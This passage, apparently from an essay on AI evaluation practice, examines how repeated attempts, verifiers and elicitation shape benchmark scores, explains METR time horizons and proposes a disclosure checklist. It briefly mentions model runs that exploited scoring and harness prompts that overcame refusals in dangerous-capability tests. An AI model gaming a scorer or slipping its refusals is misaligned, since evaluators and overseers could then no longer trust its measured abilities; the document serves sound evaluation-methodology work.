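Anthropic's article also shows that repeated attempts can be cheap. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known security flaws in real software, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of tasks when model use was limited to $2 per task. With 30 attempts and no such limit, it succeeded on 66.7%, at about $45 per task. An attempt succeeds when the software crashes, which an attacker could see without an answer key.

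Biology tests can avoid choosing a k by including people. For its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 system card (2025), Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Participants could question the model repeatedly but had to judge its answers themselves, so the result reflects how well people can spot bad advice. The trial did not test whether anyone could use their plan to obtain a working weapon.

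Tests of AI research ability more often score single attempts. OpenAI's deep research system card used pass@1 for a test that asks the model to reproduce code changes by the company's own engineers. Pass@1 is a sensible measure of how much work an engineer could hand over to the model. But it may understate how far a laboratory could automate its research, because a laboratory can run hundreds of agents and keep the best result when it can reliably measure success, for example by the speed of a program.

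Some laboratories now also report how long a task their agents can complete in internal work. Naam takes such figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and criticises Anthropic for not releasing similarly detailed data. These figures use the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is expected to complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty. It does not measure how long a model can work on its own, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

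1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and marks each run as a pass or a fail. People review runs that may have exploited the scoring, and change the marks where necessary.
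4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is

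h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Each of the six runs counts separately, so the measure is based on pass@1. A model that succeeds in one of the six runs gets one-sixth credit.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned in May that its older tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, and the November report added longer and harder tasks.

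The 27 hours are for a skilled person who is new to the project. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who know much less about a piece of software than its maintainers do. Someone familiar with the project might do the same work considerably faster.

### What a 50% threshold implies

A 50% horizon could mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length or that it always completes the same half. METR's data show a mixture of the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

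With an oracle verifier and six attempts, GPT-5 would therefore have completed about two thirds of these tasks. If a user needed all six attempts to succeed, it would have met that standard on only one third of them. A person with no way to check the results could expect about half of them to be wrong.

METR also publishes 80% horizons for models it tested on its older tasks, and they are much shorter than the 50% horizons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11 to 1. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about two and a half hours.

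That conversion is rough, because the ratio depends heavily on the shape of the curve, as METR (2026) showed in an analysis of its own method. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Using the ratio after that change, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about six hours at 80%.

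Neither threshold is high enough for work that nobody checks. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a task length of about seven seconds, but this estimate depends more on the shape of the curve than on the model's ability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, explaining that they would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks or a different method could change the result considerably. A time horizon is the wrong measurement for a user who needs 99% reliability, and hundreds of runs on the actual task would be more informative.

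### How certain are the horizons?

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, according to METR's analysis. The older set has only about 230 tasks, and this alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of public tasks about optimising code and models. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

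In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is another reason to be cautious about an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, since a small change in a model's ability could shift its horizon a long way within the 2-to-30-minute range.

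Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR averages only successful human attempts, which resembles dropping a model's failed runs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts increased the estimated task lengths and raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than the horizon of any particular model.

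These uncertainties affect the comparison with work inside laboratories. Naam estimates that the best models on September 1, 2026, have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam's extrapolation was probably too high, because it is almost the same as the horizon that METR measured for 50% success in November, and an 80% horizon should be much shorter than a 50% one. With an 80% horizon of two and a half to six hours, METR's tasks would give a figure 13 to 30 times OpenAI's. That gap is still large, about what one would expect if internal work is less well specified and harder to check.

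### Testing a model at its strongest

Elicitation is an evaluator's work to get the best performance out of a model, such as improving the prompt, adding tools, raising the budget or allowing more attempts. METR does some of this when it uses practice tasks to choose a harness. It takes the final measurement on separate tasks, which keeps it from tuning the harness to the test.

When the purpose is to rule out a danger, there is a good case for giving the model as much help as possible. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator gave the model at least as much help as an attacker would. Attackers can spend months on a single target, and next year they may have better harnesses than evaluators have today. A developer that has released a model's weights for download can't take them back when someone finds a way to get more out of the model.

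A model that fails with expert prompts, good tools, many attempts and an oracle verifier will very probably fail for someone who has none of these, but a success under those conditions doesn't mean an ordinary user would succeed too.

Even a thorough test may fail to rule anything out. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. To reach that conclusion from capability tests alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks.

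More elicitation might have produced a higher score, since nobody can show that they have found the best possible prompt or harness. The score is therefore a lower limit on what the model could do with more help, but closer to an upper limit for a user with less help. If a company quotes the score without saying how much help the model had, readers can't tell which limit applies to them.

The figure misleads people who take it as a measure of ordinary competence. Someone who reads that Sonnet 4.5 reproduces 66.7% of security flaws may expect it to succeed two times out of three, but it reproduced only 28.9% on a cheap attempt. Automatic scoring adds to the problem. METR found in follow-up work that performance drops substantially when people judge a model's output as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried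 six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, though two were at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A strongly elicited score can exaggerate danger as well as usefulness. If an evaluator uses an answer key to pick the one good biology answer out of 20, the result describes an attacker who already knows the answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one good answer, but a novice who can't recognize a good answer still has only a 5% chance of picking one. A developer that treated 64% as the risk from the novice might withhold a useful model for little benefit. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, many people would accept that mistake because underestimating the risk would be much worse. But the evaluator can often reduce the error by giving the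 model only the checks an attacker would plausibly have and allowing only as many attempts as that attacker could make.

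## What should an evaluation report disclose?

To judge how well a test matches a job, a reader has to know how many attempts the model had and what checked them. Laws and standards require only some of this information, and most of the detailed guidance is voluntary.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should involve. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). External validity means that test results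 hold under real conditions. Requiring it ought to rule out a score that depends on an answer key no user has, but the principle is too general to determine which numbers a developer should publish.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a more specific standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard requires a developer's report to "briefly describe sampling/generation strategies", such as best-of-n, and to state whether the model had tools or scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent).

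A developer who follows STREAM therefore has to disclose that it chose the best of several answers, but not how often a single answer was right. STREAM does call for results under different test conditions, or a statement that the developer tried only one. But according to a footnote, changing the sampling strategy alone usually doesn't count as a different condition.

The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a model has the same gap. Its fictional developer collects five responses per question, submits the highest-scoring one, and makes up to three more attempts at questions with low scores. The text omits the source of those scores. If they come from the test's own grader, the harness is using the answer key as a verifier. In the sample results, the model averages 52.6% over five runs and scores 63.7% with best-of-5. The best-of-5 run also had a higher resource limit, so a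 reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from selection.

The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, warns in its guide for outside evaluators that the method of combining several attempts at a question "affects what is being measured", and asks them to "clearly document both the metric and the aggregation method used". Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every question and has five attempts at each. It scores 99% if one success is enough, 68% if most attempts must succeed, 60% if the attempts are averaged, and 8% if all five must succeed.

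The Network's guide does not cover agents, although many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including Zhu and colleagues' *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the source of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist is for people who build benchmarks and can help them find a faulty grader, but whoever runs the benchmark decides how many retries to allow.

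The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance that covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and endorses its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. With full transcripts, a reader could often work out the first-output score.

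Rabanser and other Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, with results reported for each task. Neither their proposals nor the draft passages they quote include a request for scores with and without the verifier.

A common data format could save evaluators from writing out such details by hand. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose one for agents in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*. Each result contains the answer shown to the user, the agent's tool calls, an explanation written for evaluators and, optionally, logs. The format has no field for the number of attempts or for rejected outputs, so an agent that generates five answers and returns one can look the same as an agent that generates only one. Wattamwar and colleagues describe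 the format as early work and expect the fields to change, so they could still add a count of attempts.

Safe behaviour has even less coverage. The International Network excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people do something, known as uplift. NIST has begun work on uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. (SI appears to stand for superintelligence.)

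### A minimum disclosure

Ten items would let a reader work out what most scores mean. Many of them need only a number or a sentence.

1. The claim the score supports. "The model solves this share of problems" and "the model and our selection software solve this share together" need different evidence.
2. Every verifier and the information it uses. A check may rely on the answer key, on tests the model can see, on another model's opinion or on a person. These sources differ in how often they are wrong and in who has access to them. The list should include legality filters and automatic retries after unreadable replies.
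3. Attempts allowed and attempts used. With an answer key and a limit of ten attempts, a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task scores almost 100%, and one that succeeds on 30% scores 97%. The stronger model uses 1.1 attempts per task on average and the weaker one 3.2, so this figure separates them far better than the final score does.
4. Feedback given to the model. After a rejection, the harness may repeat the prompt, pass on an error message or explain the mistake. If somebody who knows the solution wrote the explanation, part of the success belongs to that person.
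5. First-output success and final success, side by side and on the same tasks. The difference shows how much the verifier and the extra attempts added. If the two figures come from runs that also differ in memory, tools or time limits, the evaluator should list those differences.
6. The false-pass rate on a held-out check. The evaluator regrades a random sample of outputs by a stricter method that the harness never used, such as extra tests or an expert's review. Raw counts are best, because some people use the term for the share of wrong answers that pass and others for the share of passing answers that are wrong.
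7. Excluded runs, with the reasons. Giving the score a second time with every excluded run counted as a failure shows how much the exclusions could matter.
8. The total number of tasks attempted. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a list of successes came from ten tasks or from thousands.
9. Cost per task, including failed attempts and the verifier's own computation. A buyer can then compare the assisted model with a stronger model that needs only one attempt.
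10. Whether users would have the same verifier. If they wouldn't, the first-output score is usually the better forecast.

A disclosure like the third item can be short, as in Anthropic's note on its τ-bench scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had raised the limit on an agent's steps from 30 to 100, and it reported that most runs finished in under 30 steps and only one went above 50. Readers can tell from this that the higher limit affected few runs.

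The same announcement shows why the eighth item matters. Anthropic tested its own models on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the OpenAI scores it used for comparison covered a subset of 477. A score of 70% on the subset could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems the model would solve. Anthropic disclosed the difference, so readers could allow for it.

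Even a small sample gives useful information about the false-pass rate. If an expert checks 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds them all correct, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). If the expert checks only 50 and finds no errors, the limit is about 6%.

Safety evaluations need three more items:

11. For a dangerous capability, an upper estimate of how often the model could succeed, given the attempts and checks that a plausible attacker would have. If 20 attempts at a task all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 14%, so "no successes" is an incomplete result.
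12. For safe behaviour, the share of scenarios in which every run was clean, with the number of runs per scenario. A run in which the harness blocked a forbidden action does not count as clean.
13. A label on each figure that states which of these two things it measures. Without a label, a reader could mistake the share of scenarios with at least one clean run for the much stricter share in which every run was clean.

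STREAM partly covers the upper estimate, because McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. But a maximum over whole runs can be too low. If a model answers only the first half of the questions correctly in one run and only the second half in another, the maximum is 50%, although someone who could recognise the right answers could get all of them from those two runs.

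Researchers at Princeton University recommend that reports on safe behaviour include how serious the failures were as well as how often they occurred. A failure rate alone counts a badly formatted reply the same as a deleted database.

### Anthropic's May 2025 score on the form

Anthropic obtained the "high compute" scores it reported for SWE-bench Verified by filtering and ranking several attempts per problem. The table applies the ten general items to these scores. The three safety items do not apply.

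| Item | What Anthropic published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Says Opus 4 leads on the benchmark, citing the standard score; no separate claim for the "high compute" score | Partly answered |
| 2. Verifiers | Visible regression tests, then an internal scoring model; no information from hidden tests | Mostly answered |
| 3. Attempts | "Multiple parallel attempts" | Open |
| 4. Feedback | None mentioned, and parallel attempts leave little room for it | Answered by implication |
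| 5. First and final success | Opus 4: 72.5% and 79.4%; Sonnet 4: 72.7% and 80.2% | Answered |
| 6. False passes | Nothing | Open |
| 7. Excluded runs | Scores cover all problems; nothing on attempts that crashed or timed out | Partly answered |
| 8. Total tasks | 500 | Answered |
| 9. Cost | Price per million tokens, but not the number of tokens used | Open |
| 10. Users' verifier | The tests come with the project; no word on access to the scoring model | Partly answered |

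Anthropic did well on the most important item, since it published both scores and quoted the lower one in its main text.

Selection may also slightly inflate the standard scores. For each benchmark, Anthropic reported the higher of its results with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. For SWE-bench Verified, that was the result without extended thinking. If Anthropic ran each mode once and the two were equally good, reporting the higher score would add about half a point to one point on average, judging by the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. This is small compared with the roughly seven points that the "high compute" procedure added.

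The entry on false passes is unresolved because the hidden tests sometimes accept wrong patches, and Anthropic did not say how many of its successes also passed a stricter check.

If Anthropic also reported the number of attempts per problem, the average cost, and the share of problems with at least one correct patch, readers would have most of what they need to interpret Opus 4's result. People often quote scores without their footnotes, so the main facts should be in the same sentence as the score. The sentence for Opus 4 could read, "Opus 4 solved 79.4% of 500 problems with visible tests and a scoring model choosing among n attempts, and 72.5% with one attempt," with the actual number in place of n.

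### Two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize already publishes some scores in pairs. In November 2026 it verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

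The gap of almost 30 points is not evidence of a verifier effect. In the September test of GPT-6 Astra, the two set-ups differed in how much of its earlier reasoning the model kept, and neither used a verifier. If the November set-ups worked the same way, the gap comes from this difference in memory. The disclosure form would then list "none" under verifiers and show the difference in memory next to the two scores.

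Publishing both scores also makes progress easier to see. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapted score could rise only from 99.9% to 100%, while the standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%. The adapted score is still the better guide for a company that plans to use OpenAI's models with the same memory features.

### When full disclosure costs too much

Repeated runs can be expensive, especially for agents that work for hours. The International Network considers it an open question what evaluators with small budgets should do first. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that disclosure expectations depend on the system's possible impact and risk.

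Much of this information takes almost no extra work to obtain, however. If a harness collects several independent attempts at each task, grading all of them gives the average single-attempt score without any new model runs. If it retries one attempt at a time, the first outputs are already in the log. The main exception is an agent whose work the harness checks between steps. Measuring its performance without the verifier requires new runs.

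Even then, a random sample of the tasks may be enough. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, a verifier lets an agent solve nine it would otherwise fail, but makes it fail two it would otherwise solve. On a sample of 100 tasks, the measured gain would be about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Running all 500 tasks in a benchmark would reduce the margin to about 3. The smaller sample is too imprecise to compare two similar models, but it would easily distinguish a gain of 7 points from one of 30.

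An evaluator with little money could publish the limit on attempts, the first-output score from the log or a sample of tasks, the number of excluded runs, and the result of checking 50 accepted answers.

### When the verifier is a trade secret

A company can disclose what its verifier contributes without explaining how it works, which matters if it has spent a lot of money on the verifier and doesn't want competitors to copy it. A reduced disclosure would include the scores with and without the verifier, the kinds of information the verifier uses, the number of attempts as a range (such as 2 to 10 or 11 to 100), and the cost as a multiple of the cost of a single attempt.

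As a similar compromise, the Evaluation Context Protocol by Wattamwar and colleagues lets a developer keep an agent's raw reasoning private and give evaluators a structured explanation instead. The weakness is that the agent under test supplies the explanation, so evaluators should compare it with the recorded tool calls where possible.

An outside body could also inspect the confidential details and confirm the published summary. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, and anyone who vouches for a secret verifier should do the same. If a company won't give even a range for the number of attempts, readers can't reliably compare its assisted score with another company's.

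### When describing the harness would help an attacker

For dangerous capabilities, a complete description of the harness could serve as instructions for misuse. The most sensitive parts are the prompts that overcame a model's refusals, the tools that made an attack work, and the test questions. An attacker gains much less from learning that a model had ten attempts and an automatic check for whether a program crashed.

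McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, instead of publishing them, and include a statement from that body in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such bodies.

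ISED likewise distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. Applied to the disclosure form, this could work as follows:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Public | The number of attempts, the type of verifier, first-output and final scores, the upper estimate and its label |
| Trusted body | Also the prompts, tools, harness code and transcripts, including rejected outputs |
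| Developer | Also the specific weaknesses that it needs to fix |

Results for individual tasks usually belong with the trusted body, because they could show an attacker which methods work. ISED advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from published details, and people might learn more from a list of solved hacking challenges than from the total number solved.

The trusted body should state what it examined. It can confirm that the first-output score is genuine if it read the harness code and a sample of rejected outputs, but not if it saw only the developer's summary. If even the scores are too sensitive to publish, the developer can state whether the upper estimate exceeds the danger threshold in its safety policy, and the trusted body can confirm that the scores support this claim.
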